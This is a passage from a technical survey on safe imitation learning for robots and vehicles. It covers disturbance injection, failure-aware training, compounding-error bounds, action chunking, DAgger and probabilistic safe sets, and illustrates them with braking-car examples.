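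Ciftci and colleagues also had a person fly a small quadrotor with a game controller. They tested the resulting policies five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which were new. Plain behavior cloning collided in 11 of the 20 runs, and SAFE-GIL collided in none. Adding a safety filter to plain behavior cloning helped less. The filtered policy still collided in 40 percent of runs in one layout, because the filter used a model in which the drone could tilt instantly. SAFE-GIL used the same model to choose its disturbances, but the error probably mattered less there because the person still has to recover from a slightly misdirected push, and that recovery is recorded.

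Random noise did not make the policy safer in either simulation. Ciftci and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART, a method that fits the noise to the imitator's measured errors. Random pushes tend to cancel out instead of adding up as pushes toward an obstacle do.

SAFE-GIL's grid calculation is practical for only about five or six state variables. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces it with a simulator. The paper's method, MPC-SafeGIL, simulates hundreds of action sequences from the current state and combines those that stay farthest from failure into a single sequence. It then applies a disturbance in the opposite direction to that sequence's first action. To see why this works, suppose a disturbance can cancel up to 2 of the car's 5 m/s² of braking. The driver effectively has 3 m/s² left, so we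 can find the driver's best response within that limit and aim the disturbance against it. The proof assumes that actions enter the dynamics linearly and relies on a first-order approximation.

The method did better than plain behavior cloning on several systems.

| Test | Behavior cloning | MPC-SafeGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Racing simulator, average distance on a new track | 26 m | 68 m |
| Quadrotor in simulation, safe runs | 41% | 73% |
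| Real quadrotor, safe runs | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Random noise didn't help a simulated four-legged robot, although DART helped somewhat. In the racing simulator, Gaussian noise raised the average distance on the new track to 49 m, and uniform noise raised it to 43 m. Qiu and colleagues suggest that at racing speeds even a slight push takes the car to new states.

In one failure, the plain quadrotor policy backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backward, even when there was a clear opening ahead. Its demonstrations contained few states with a backward velocity, so it had little to copy once it was moving backward.

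Recorded recoveries are useful only if the demonstrator knows how to recover. In the racing test, Qiu and colleagues also tried DAgger, which collects the expert's actions for states the imitator has visited. It did worse than behavior cloning because the expert, a simple program that steers toward the nearest waypoint, steered poorly when the car was far from its usual path. Disturbances that are too strong cause a similar problem because they can push the system into states that no demonstrator could recover from. *PGDG* (2026) instead generates recoveries in a simulator that checks whether they are physically possible.

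### Using failures without copying them

A crash can help locate the edge of the viability kernel from the outside. If a driver going 20 m/s brakes fully 39 m from the wall and still hits it, that state is unviable. Together with the near-miss at 41 m, this places the edge at that speed between 39 and 41 m. The crash is informative only because the driver braked as hard as possible. If a driver coasts into the wall from 60 m away, the crash doesn't show whether 60 m was enough to stop.

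In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use collisions only to estimate how good states and actions are. They train the policy only on successful runs, giving more weight to actions with high estimated values. Collisions lower the estimates for dangerous areas, so actions that led through those areas get less weight even when the run succeeded.

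In a study published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training a robot in three simulated rooms. Ten percent of the training data came from runs that ended in a collision. When training the value estimates, Wang and colleagues used only 1.5 percent collision data so that the robot wouldn't become too cautious.

| Training | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning on successes | 13.1% | 82.2% |
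| Offline reinforcement learning on successes | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on mixed data | 14.8% | 80.8% |
| Failures used only for value estimates | 10.9% | 85.3% |

The order supports their argument, but the differences are small, and the spreads of 1.6 to 3.7 points around the collision rates overlap. A large effect would be surprising, since the method can only reweight successful actions and can't supply a recovery that no successful run contains. Its value estimates also depend on what the robot did in the recorded failures, so a state can get a low value even if a better action would have prevented the failure.

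Excluding all failures from the policy's training data may be too strict. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) reports that adding failed runs can make training unstable, because their actions follow a different distribution, but that selected failures improve a robot's performance when they complement the successful runs. A failed run may still include useful actions, such as a good reach for a cup that the robot later drops.

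### Finding the edge in simulation

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) collect failures in a simulator to find out where an already trained robot policy can be trusted. They build a visual copy of the robot's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, then move the objects and disturb the robot's actions. They simulate roughly 500 runs per task, and about 40 percent fail.

A network first scores each state and action by whether the target object is visible, looks familiar to the policy and is in a good position to grasp. Call this score h. A second network learns the worst score still to come,

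Q(s, a) = min( h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ),

where π is the robot's policy and γ is a discount just below 1. This resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion, but with the policy's own next action in place of the best one. A negative Q therefore predicts that this policy will fail, though a better one might not.

When Q is negative, a filter adjusts the proposed action in small steps that raise Q, which only works if Q increases toward safe actions. Ahmed and Begum train Q to peak at actions from successful runs, so the filter can use it to move back toward safe actions, while failures help locate the boundary of the safe region. They compared Q with a barrier-style classifier trained on the same data. The classifier detected unsafe steps almost as well, but it was nearly flat across 97 percent of the unsafe region. Only 7 percent of its corrections reached an action that TAIL-Safe's own Q function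 rated as safe. That measure favors TAIL-Safe, but a filter can't use a flat function to find a safer action.

With objects shifted by up to 5 cm and rotated by up to 30 degrees, the policy alone succeeded in 20 to 25 percent of runs. With the filter, it succeeded in every run, including 50 on a real robot for each of two tasks. Fifty successes per task are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. Larger shifts made the predictions unreliable. The simulator had predicted success for 8 percent of the grasps that failed in reality, so the learned boundary of the safe set may be slightly too wide near contact. Ahmed and Begum describe the safe set as empirical and claim no formal guarantee.

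The companion paper *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) uses no failure data but defines an "execution guarantee". A policy has this guarantee from a set of states if it reaches its highest attainable success rate when started there. A policy whose highest attainable success rate is 85 percent can therefore have the guarantee and fail 15 percent of the time.

The set contains states from which the goal is visible and the camera image resembles the demonstrations. Ahmed and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem to show that a robot can stay inside the set, assuming that it can immediately move in any direction and that nothing new blocks its view. The first assumption is reasonable for a slow robot arm but fails for the braking car, which can't stop instantly. The published formula multiplies two scores that are never negative and counts a state as safe if the product is zero or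 more, so it excludes nothing and needs a positive threshold to work. In tests on a real robot without distracting objects, adding a recovery controller raised success rates from 55–70 percent to 84–87 percent. This is good evidence that staying in familiar views helps the robot finish its task, but it doesn't show where harm begins.

### Demonstrations that succeed and do damage

A log can contain failures that nobody has labeled. If success means only that a robot put a box on a shelf, a run counts as a success even if the robot knocked over a wine glass. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a damage measure to two robot simulators. Every tracked object starts with a health of 100, which falls when excessive force, heat, cold or liquid damages the object.

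The researchers had people demonstrate five household tasks, with and without a live display of each object's health, and trained imitators on different selections of the data. On a countertop-wiping task, an imitator trained on all the demonstrations always finished, but safely only 35 percent of the time. Training only on demonstrations recorded with the live display, or filtering out damaging behavior afterward, substantially increased the share of safe completions.

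One filter deletes every run in which any object's health falls below 95. Another deletes only the steps that lead to too much damage within the next eight steps. The second keeps more data, but Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that it is short-sighted. In the car example, suppose a driver travelling at 20 m/s starts full braking 39 m from the wall, 0.1 s too late, and hits it 3.4 s later. If the log has an entry every 0.1 s, the second filter deletes the last 0.8 s, when the driver was braking correctly, and keeps the late reaction that caused the crash.

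Balaji and colleagues compared two policies on a real robot, one trained on data selected by the whole-run filter and the other on demonstrations recorded without the display. Over 20 trials each, the first policy behaved unsafely in 15 percent and the second in 75 percent, and they completed the task at similar rates. Some of the improvement may come from the display rather than the filter, because the filtered data also included demonstrations recorded with the display.

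### What to copy, what to keep and what to delete

Suppose the driver who braked at 41 m had first coasted from 60 m. An imitator should copy the braking, because it may need to brake after an error of its own.

The learner should copy the coasting only while the remaining margin exceeds the distance its own errors could use up. If it may react 0.1 s late, it needs a margin of at least 2 m at this speed, so it should stop copying the coasting at 42 m. The last meter of coasting still helps locate the edge of the viable states, because the driver's successful stop proves that those states are viable. A crash after full braking can also help locate the edge by showing which states are not viable, but the learner should never copy the late reaction that caused the crash.

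Some near-misses are best deleted. If a driver stopped in time only because the road was dry, and the log doesn't record the road surface, the run puts the boundary between safe and unsafe driving in the wrong place for a wet road. Runs in which something broke at an unknown time are also best deleted, because guessing which action caused the break could label a safe action as unsafe.

The 2 m allowance covers a single late reaction, but an imitator can make an error at every step, and each error changes the state in which it chooses its next action.

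## How small copying errors grow

How quickly an imitator's errors build up depends partly on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. An imitator can copy discrete actions exactly, but it is almost always slightly off when copying continuous ones.

### Discrete actions

Suppose the demonstrator chooses among a few actions, such as left, right and brake, and always makes the same choice in the same state. Let e be the imitator's error rate, the probability that it would choose differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the T steps of the demonstrator's runs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of T.

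To derive it, start the imitator and the demonstrator in the same state. Until the imitator first makes a different choice, both pass through the same states, so the first departure must happen in a state on the demonstrator's path. The chance that it happens at step t is at most eₜ, the imitator's error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step. Adding up the steps gives

P(the imitator departs within T steps) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = Te.

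In the worst case, every step after a departure goes as badly as possible. If each step's penalty is between 0 and 1, a departure adds at most T to the run's total penalty. The probability of a departure is at most Te, so the expected added penalty is at most T × Te = T²e.

For safety, we need only the first bound. If the demonstrator never fails, the imitator can fail only in runs where it departs from the demonstrator's behavior, so its failure probability is at most Te. If the demonstrator sometimes fails, the imitator's failure probability is higher by at most Te. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, copying errors add at most 10 percentage points to the failure probability. With T = 1,000, the bound is 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Keeping the bound at 1 percent over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of one in 100,000.

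Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach the T²e bound. For example, suppose an imitator takes a wrong first action in 10 percent of runs and otherwise copies perfectly. Over T = 100 steps, its average error rate per step is e = 0.001. If the wrong first action costs 1 at every step, the expected added cost is 10, which equals T²e.

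Small copying errors can grow when a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In the simplest version, the program should keep repeating the same digit, 0 or 1, but at each step it flips its last output by mistake with probability e. After the first flip, every output is wrong until a second flip. With e = 0.001, a sequence of 100 outputs contains an average of only 0.1 flips but about 4.7 wrong outputs.

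The Te bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts errors in the same run separately. An imitator that disagrees with the demonstrator at every step of one run in 1,000, and nowhere else, has an error rate of 0.1 percent per step. It also departs from the demonstrator in only 0.1 percent of runs, however long they are.

### Learning the distribution of whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, take advantage of this by measuring error over whole runs. Their imitator minimizes the log loss, which is the sum over all recorded steps of

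ln(1 / the probability the imitator gives to the recorded action).

Language models usually learn to predict text by minimizing log loss. When a policy is trained this way on recorded runs, adding the logarithms of its action probabilities along a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The dynamics contribute the same factor under every policy, so minimizing log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most likely.

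The guarantee uses the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's distribution over runs, P, and the demonstrator's, Q:

D² = Σ over runs ( √P(run) − √Q(run) )².

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no runs in common. Suppose the imitator chooses from N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and the log has n independent runs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

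D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n.

Let F be the set of runs that end in failure, and suppose the demonstrator never fails. Then Q(run) = 0 for every run in F, so these runs alone contribute P(F), the sum of their P(run), to D². The imitator's failure probability is therefore at most D². With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.4 percent for the whole run, and it doesn't depend on T.

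The constant depends on the definition of D². Many textbooks halve the sum, and with their definition the failure probability is at most twice the squared distance. If the demonstrator fails with probability q, the triangle inequality gives a limit of (√q + D)². With q and D² both at 1 percent, the imitator could fail in up to 4 percent of runs. (The paper has a simpler general inequality, 2q + D², which agrees with this one when q = 0. With the paper's definition of D² it is sometimes too low. Failure probabilities of 1 and 9 percent can have a D² of only about 0.042, for which the simpler formula would allow 6.2 percent.)

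The bound can still grow with the horizon if N, the number of possible policies, does. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and ln N is about 139. If the imitator learns a separate rule for each of 100 steps, ln N is about 13,900 and the bound is roughly 100 times as large. Using one network for every step avoids this growth, but the number of possible networks is still enormous. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 settings, so the bound would require over two billion recorded runs to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 percent. Foster and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite sets of policies using other measures of complexity, which can give much tighter bounds than counting policies.

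A longer task can also require a more complicated policy, even if one network handles every step. Foster and colleagues tested this in 2024 with horizons from 50 to 500. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall in reward, measured relative to the demonstrator's reward, did not grow with the horizon. They then trained a small language model to close brackets in the correct order, using another trained model as the demonstrator. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator did worse at longer lengths. They attribute this decline to a more complex policy, because the size of the demonstrator's weights, their rough measure of complexity, also grew with length. This explanation is sensible, but the measure is indirect and closing brackets is a very narrow test of a language model.

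Log loss is also less sensitive than an error count to training that stops a little short of the best policy. Foster and colleagues show that an average shortfall in log loss adds a term that does not grow with T, while the same shortfall in the per-step error count can still grow by a factor of T.

### Continuous actions

These bounds are of little use when the demonstrator's action is a continuous quantity, such as an acceleration of 3.62 m/s². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers learning an unknown function from n exact samples. The typical error can fall to about 1/n, but the expected rate of inexact predictions stays at 100 percent. If every slight difference counts as an error, then e = 1 and Te = T. Using the Hellinger distance doesn't help, because an imitator that never exactly matches a deterministic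 demonstrator has no runs in common with it.

We can instead follow the distance between the imitator's state and the demonstrator's. Call this deviation Δₜ after t steps. Suppose that one step under the imitator's policy multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and that the imitator's copying error in a demonstrator's state moves the next state by at most e. By the triangle inequality,

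Δₜ₊₁ ≤ LΔₜ + e.

If both start in the same state, repeating this gives

Δ_T ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

Suppose the demonstrator always stays at least 1 unit away from every unviable state. The imitator then remains viable as long as its deviation is below 1. The limits for e = 0.01 are as follows.

| L | Deviation after 50 steps is at most | The limit passes the margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | never |
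| 1 | 0.5 | after 100 steps |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | at step 26 |

With L = 0.9, old errors fade as quickly as new ones arrive, and the imitator uses at most a tenth of the margin however long it runs. With L = 1, doubling the horizon requires halving e. With L = 1.1, e must be below about 0.00086 to stay within the margin for 50 steps, and about 118 times smaller than that for 100 steps.

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. A short task may also end before the errors matter. If an imitator copies the braking car's hard run but always brakes at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, it stops after 40.8 m rather than 40 m. The error uses up 0.8 m of a 20 m margin and can't grow further because the car has stopped.

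A steady demonstrator's corrections keep its own L below 1, but the recursion uses the imitator's L, so a steady demonstrator is not enough. We can write a similar recursion with the demonstrator's L, but then e must cover the imitator's errors in the states the imitator itself reaches, and ordinary training measures errors only in the demonstrator's states.

### Why a stable system can still amplify errors

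Simchowitz and colleagues show how much can go wrong in this gap, even with systems that seem easy to control. Their systems are exponentially stable, both when they follow a fixed sequence of actions and when the demonstrator controls them. This means that the effect of any disturbance stays within a bound that is proportional to the disturbance and shrinks by a constant factor each step.

An imitator is "simple" here if its average action varies smoothly with the state, its choice depends only on the current state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Ordinary behavior cloning with a smooth network and squared error produces such an imitator.

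The theorem constructs a family of stable systems and smooth demonstrators. A suitable algorithm can bring the copying error on the demonstrator's states down to some small ε. Yet for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, there is a system in the family on which the added cost in actual runs is at least a constant times

min(1.05^T · ε, a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is).

The factor 1.05^T is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as behavior cloning, even if the learner knows the cost. In a stronger version, the imitator has a fixed positive probability of a cost that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the demonstrator's cost is always zero.

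The proof uses two systems that look identical in the log but require opposite corrections. In one example from their construction, the state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the action is a pair (a₁, a₂):

- System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + a₁ and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + a₂.
- System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + a₁ and y′ = 0.2y + a₂.

Each system has its own demonstrator, who brings x to zero in a single step and lets y shrink by a factor of five. The relevant recorded runs all start with x = 0. In those runs, both demonstrators choose a₁ = −0.6y and a₂ = 0, so we can't tell from the log which system produced it. The log also has no examples of how to respond when x is not zero.

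An imitator that matches the log and responds in proportion to x must choose a₁ = kx − 0.6y for some number k. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + k in system 1 and by −0.9 + k in system 2.

| Imitator's k | Multiplier in system 1 | Multiplier in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0 | −2.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

The two multipliers always differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. Even at 1.15, an initial error of 0.001 in x grows past 1 within 50 steps.

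Both systems would settle down if the imitator did nothing. In system 1, x grows by itself but pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back. The imitator copies a₁ = −0.6y, which matches the demonstrator's behavior in every recorded state but cancels the pull that kept the system stable.

The full proof also needs a source for the first small error in x. Some runs start in another region, where the demonstrator follows a curved rule that the imitator can learn only approximately, so the imitator arrives with x slightly off zero. Near zero, a smooth policy is almost a straight line, so the imitator cannot avoid choosing k. It could escape by departing from the demonstrator on the recorded states, but a smooth policy that does so has at least a minimum error on those states, which is the cap in the theorem.

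This argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If the learner knew which system it was in, it could consider only policies that keep that system stable. A designer with a reliable model of the dynamics can therefore avoid this problem in principle, though Simchowitz and colleagues point out that searching for such policies may require a lot of computation.

The result is worse for systems that become unstable without correction, where the added loss can grow as 2^T over T steps, up to a constant cap. This holds for every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's runs, even if it uses randomness, memory or abrupt changes of action. At 20 steps, 2^T is about a million. The proof needs the number of dimensions to grow with the logarithm of T, and about 37 dimensions are enough for 50 steps.

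### Policies and data that avoid the trap

In stable systems, more complicated policies can get around the construction. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with a system whose state is a single number, x′ = ±ρx + a, where ρ is greater than 1 and the imitator doesn't know the sign. An imitator that alternates between a = ρx and a = −ρx soon picks the action that cancels x exactly. An imitator with memory can do better by working out the sign from the effect of its first action.

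A policy can also choose between the two actions by flipping a coin at each step. Each flip has an even chance of bringing x to zero, where it stays, but a wrong guess multiplies x by 2ρ. With ρ = 1.1 and an initial error of 0.001, x passes a margin of 1 only if the first nine guesses are all wrong, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. This policy keeps the average loss low by concentrating the harm in rare runs.

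Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the recorded states are "well-spread", meaning that their density changes gradually across a region, with little probability near its edge. If two smooth policies agree closely on average across such a region, they must also agree closely in most of the small neighborhoods around the recorded states. The imitator's error on the recorded states therefore also reflects how well it responds to small deviations in every direction. The resulting bound on the added cost grows only linearly with T, even if the system is unstable without control.

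A lemma in that proof connects copying accuracy to the safety margin directly. Suppose a demonstrator's corrections shrink the effect of any disturbance to at most Cρᵗ times its size after t steps, with ρ now less than 1. If the imitator's action is within

(1 − ρ)r / C

of what the demonstrator would do, everywhere within a distance r of the demonstrator's path, the imitator stays within r for the whole run. The proof is by induction. As long as the imitator has stayed within r, all its errors have been below this limit, and the sum of their fading effects is at most r, so the next state is within r too.

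We can set r just below the distance from the demonstrator's path to the nearest unviable state. With a margin of about 1, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1 is enough for any horizon. Staying close then guarantees safety, but this requires accuracy throughout a tube around the path. We can't establish that accuracy from the two recorded runs of the braking car, for the same reason we couldn't use them to certify a barrier function.

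Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on 8,192 demonstrated runs of a four-dimensional system based on their construction, and tested them for up to 32 steps. As training progressed, behavior cloning became more accurate on held-out demonstrations but deviated more in actual runs. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Taking random actions led to larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and by the end it had done better than every trained imitator. Because the system was designed to be hard, the experiment shows that standard training can produce imitators whose errors grow, but it doesn't show that this is common.

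### Committing to several actions at once

Robot policies often use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without looking at the state again until the sequence ends. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that action chunking stops errors from compounding if the system is stable under fixed sequences of actions.

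A simplified version of their argument compares two runs of the same imitator that start a distance Δ apart. Suppose the system halves any difference in state at every step, and the imitator's actions differ by no more than the states it bases them on. The imitator plans each chunk as if it were controlling a model of the system, and under its own control that model also halves differences. After ℓ steps without feedback, the original difference has shrunk to 0.5^ℓ Δ. The two planned sequences also differ, by at most 0.5^(k−1) Δ in their k-th action, and by the end of the chunk that difference has shrunk by a further 0.5^(ℓ−k). Adding everything up gives a distance of at most

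(0.5^ℓ + ℓ · 0.5^(ℓ−1)) Δ.

The multiplier from one chunk to the next is 1.5 for single actions, 1.25 for chunks of two, 0.875 for three and about 0.56 for four. Differences may therefore grow with chunks of one or two actions, but they shrink from three actions on. This step relies only on the stability of the real system and of the model under the imitator's control, so the model doesn't have to be accurate.

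In the general theorem, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policies. When chunks are this long, the expected total squared deviation, capped at 1 per step, is at most the copying error on the demonstrator's runs times a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. If leaving the viable states takes a deviation of at least 1, every run that leaves them has a total of at least 1, so the probability of failure has the same upper bound.

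The imitator has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. If it predicts eight actions but takes only the first before predicting again, it still reacts to its own errors at every step. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, even though the policy could observe the full state. This suggests that chunking has benefits beyond making up for missing information, a common explanation for why it helps.

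Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs, but the braking car doesn't meet it. Suppose a car 60 m from the wall is moving at 21 m/s, and the imitator commits to the four seconds of full braking that would stop a car moving at 20 m/s. After those four seconds, the car is 16 m from the wall and still rolling at 1 m/s, and it will hit the wall unless the imitator gets new feedback and brakes again. A long chunk can also use up the margin before the imitator gets new feedback. At 20 m/s, the car travels 20 m during each second without it.

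### Letting the demonstrator correct the imitator

Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, DAgger, in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Record the demonstrator and train an imitator on the log.
2. Let the imitator act, and ask the demonstrator for the correct action in every state it visits.
3. Add the answers to the log, train a new imitator on all of it, and repeat from step 2.
4. Keep the imitator that does best in validation.

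This lets the designer measure the error rate e on the imitator's own states. The cost bound then depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The bound comes from comparing runs that the imitator starts and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u to the cost, and only if the imitator chooses wrongly at that step. Over T steps, the added cost is at most uTe.

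If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small as the horizon T grows. If one mistake does harm at every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes T²e again.

To measure safety, we can count the first failure as 1 and everything else as 0. Then u is the largest increase in failure probability that one wrong action can cause. If, in every state the imitator visits, the demonstrator could still avoid failure after any single wrong action, then u is 0 and the imitator never fails. But if the imitator can reach 40 m at 20 m/s, where the car has no margin left, braking too softly once makes a crash certain, so u = 1 and the limit is Te.

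DAgger's theorem adds a learning error to this bound. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the imitators has an added cost of at most uTe plus a constant, where e is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. The constant is acceptable when the total cost is in the hundreds, but it makes the bound uninformative for a failure probability, which can't exceed 1. Running more rounds shrinks the constant roughly in proportion, so a useful safety guarantee requires many more rounds.

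Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space, with a person supplying the correct steering. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After five rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 data points each, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it didn't fall at all. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's imitator got stuck too, but it then received the correct actions there and learned to get free.

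DAgger collects its data by letting an unfinished policy drive. The game puts a kart back on the track when it falls off, but a real car would need a simulator or a supervisor who can take over. The demonstrator's corrections also have to be good in unfamiliar states, and they were not in the racing test by Qiu and colleagues.

Expert correction may also be less necessary than the older bounds imply. For discrete actions, Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods can't improve on log-loss cloning in general if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's and use the same parameters at every step. They also construct problems where interaction helps a lot, for example when the first part of the demonstrator's behavior is very hard to copy but correcting afterward is simple.

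### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For continuous systems that are unstable when left alone, the log must contain more than the demonstrator's ordinary runs. Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise can be enough, without any rounds of correction. While the demonstrator controls the system, a computer adds a small random amount to each action. The log records the action the demonstrator intended, as it does in the methods that push the system toward danger. The designer then trains an imitator on a mixture of noisy and ordinary runs.

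The noise added to the demonstrator's actions doesn't have to reach every state near the demonstrator's path. An imitator errs in its actions, so its errors can push the system only in directions that actions can move it. The noise pushes the system in the same directions, and farthest in those where the system amplifies errors most. The log therefore contains the most varied corrections where the imitator will need them.

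The imitator also needs ordinary runs, without added noise. In a nonlinear system, noise shifts the average path as well as spreading states around it, so an imitator trained only on noisy runs can learn a slightly wrong path. Zhang and colleagues construct cases in which this training leaves a squared error proportional to the fourth power of the noise level. Collecting more noisy runs almost never removes the error, but in these cases a single run without noise would distinguish the possible demonstrators.

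The guarantee requires that the demonstrator keeps the system stable and that both the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy are smooth. A robot's foot hitting the ground or a gripper closing on a cup can violate the smoothness condition. Noise still worked well on two simulated running robots. On the simpler one, the imitator matched the methods that collect data in several rounds when given enough noise. On the humanoid, this noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART's fitted noise.

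Random noise didn't improve safety in the SAFE-GIL simulations, but that doesn't contradict these results. An imitator trained with small random pushes learns to return to the demonstrator's path, which is enough for safety if the path has a wide margin and the imitator starts on it. It seldom sees how to recover when most of the margin is gone.

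## When the same action can have different outcomes

Randomness in the system itself, such as ice on the road or a gust of wind, remains even after a designer turns off the noise they added to the demonstrator's actions. With this randomness, the proof that an agent is safe if it chooses only recorded actions no longer holds.

### A recorded action with an unrecorded outcome

That proof relied on a recorded action leading to the same next state as in the log. Suppose the integer version of the braking car is on an icy road. Each time the driver tries to slow down, the car has a 1 percent chance of slipping and keeping its speed. In the log, a driver at distance 6 and speed 4 slows to 3 and reaches (3, 3). An agent that copies this action ends up at (2, 4) one time in a hundred. The log has no entry for that state, and the car can't stop in time from there.

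The proof still works if the log covers every possible outcome of every recorded action, including outcomes that didn't occur while the demonstrator was driving. But we can't tell from the log alone whether it does. If an action leads to some outcome once in a thousand times, a log with 100 examples of that action will miss the outcome about 90 percent of the time.

On the icy road, the car could slip at every step, so no moving car is certain to stop in time, however far it is from the wall, but some states are much safer than others. A slip at speed v uses up v units of spare distance, because the car moves v units and still has to slow down from the same speed. At (6, 4) there is no spare distance, so all four attempts to slow down must succeed, which has a probability of 0.99⁴, or about 96.1 percent. The table gives the risk for a driver at speed 4 who tries to slow down at every step.

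| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Probability of hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 7 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 9 | 3 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.06% |

The risk drops sharply in the last row because the car can then survive any single slip.

A recursion gives these probabilities for any system with finitely many states and actions. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of avoiding failure for k more steps from state s. It is 0 in a failed state. Elsewhere V₀(s) is 1, and

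Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of the average of Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the average is over the possible next states s′. This is the recursion for the viability kernel with probabilities in place of membership.

### From certainty to a probability over a horizon

If the disturbance has a limit, the designer can still require certainty, as with the wet road that weakens the brakes by at most a fifth. But many models use Gaussian noise, which has no limit. If the noise acts on every part of the state, it can move the system into any region, including the failure set, in a single step. Every action then has some chance of immediate failure, so no state is certain to be safe.

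In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) look for a set of states such that, from any of them, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with at least a given probability, rather than with certainty. In one example, a controller with limited heating and cooling power has to keep a room between 23 and 28°C when it is 15°C outside. Each minute, a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5°C changes the room's temperature. From any starting temperature in the range, the best policy keeps the room in range for 50 minutes with probability at least 98 percent.

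A room that stays in range for 50 minutes is still in the set, so the same guarantee applies again. The probability of staying in range is at least 0.98² over 100 minutes and at least about 56 percent over a day. These bounds are very pessimistic, because a room that has reached the middle of the range is much safer than one that starts at the edge. But no controller can keep the room in range forever. Even if the controller aims for exactly 25.5°C, a disturbance of five or more standard deviations takes the room out of range, and this has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million each minute. The chance of staying in range for ten years is therefore at most about 5 percent.

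Gao and his coauthors also prove that a system can stay in a set forever with positive probability only if it can stay in part of the set with certainty. When there are finitely many states, the proof is short. Let M be the highest probability of staying forever from any state. For a state with this probability, M is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states. None of these exceeds M, so they must all equal M. The system can therefore stay among the states with probability M with certainty. These states are the parked cars in the icy road example, and there are none in the room example.

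The theorem also covers infinitely many states, but only if a best state exists. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent risk of failing in its first step, and that risk halves at every step after that. The machine has about a 98 percent chance of running forever, but it is never certain to survive the next step.

### Safe records that reflect luck

If a driver at (10, 4) on the icy road keeps the speed at 4 for one step, they reach (6, 4) and then have a 3.9 percent chance of crashing. That is about 66 times the risk of slowing down immediately. But a log of ten such runs has a 67 percent chance of containing no crashes.

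An action with a 1 percent crash risk has about a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of causing no crashes in 50 trials. If a log contains 100 such actions, each tried 50 times, about 61 of them will show no crashes. A designer who permits only those 61 has not reduced the risk, because each still has the same 1 percent crash risk as the other 39.

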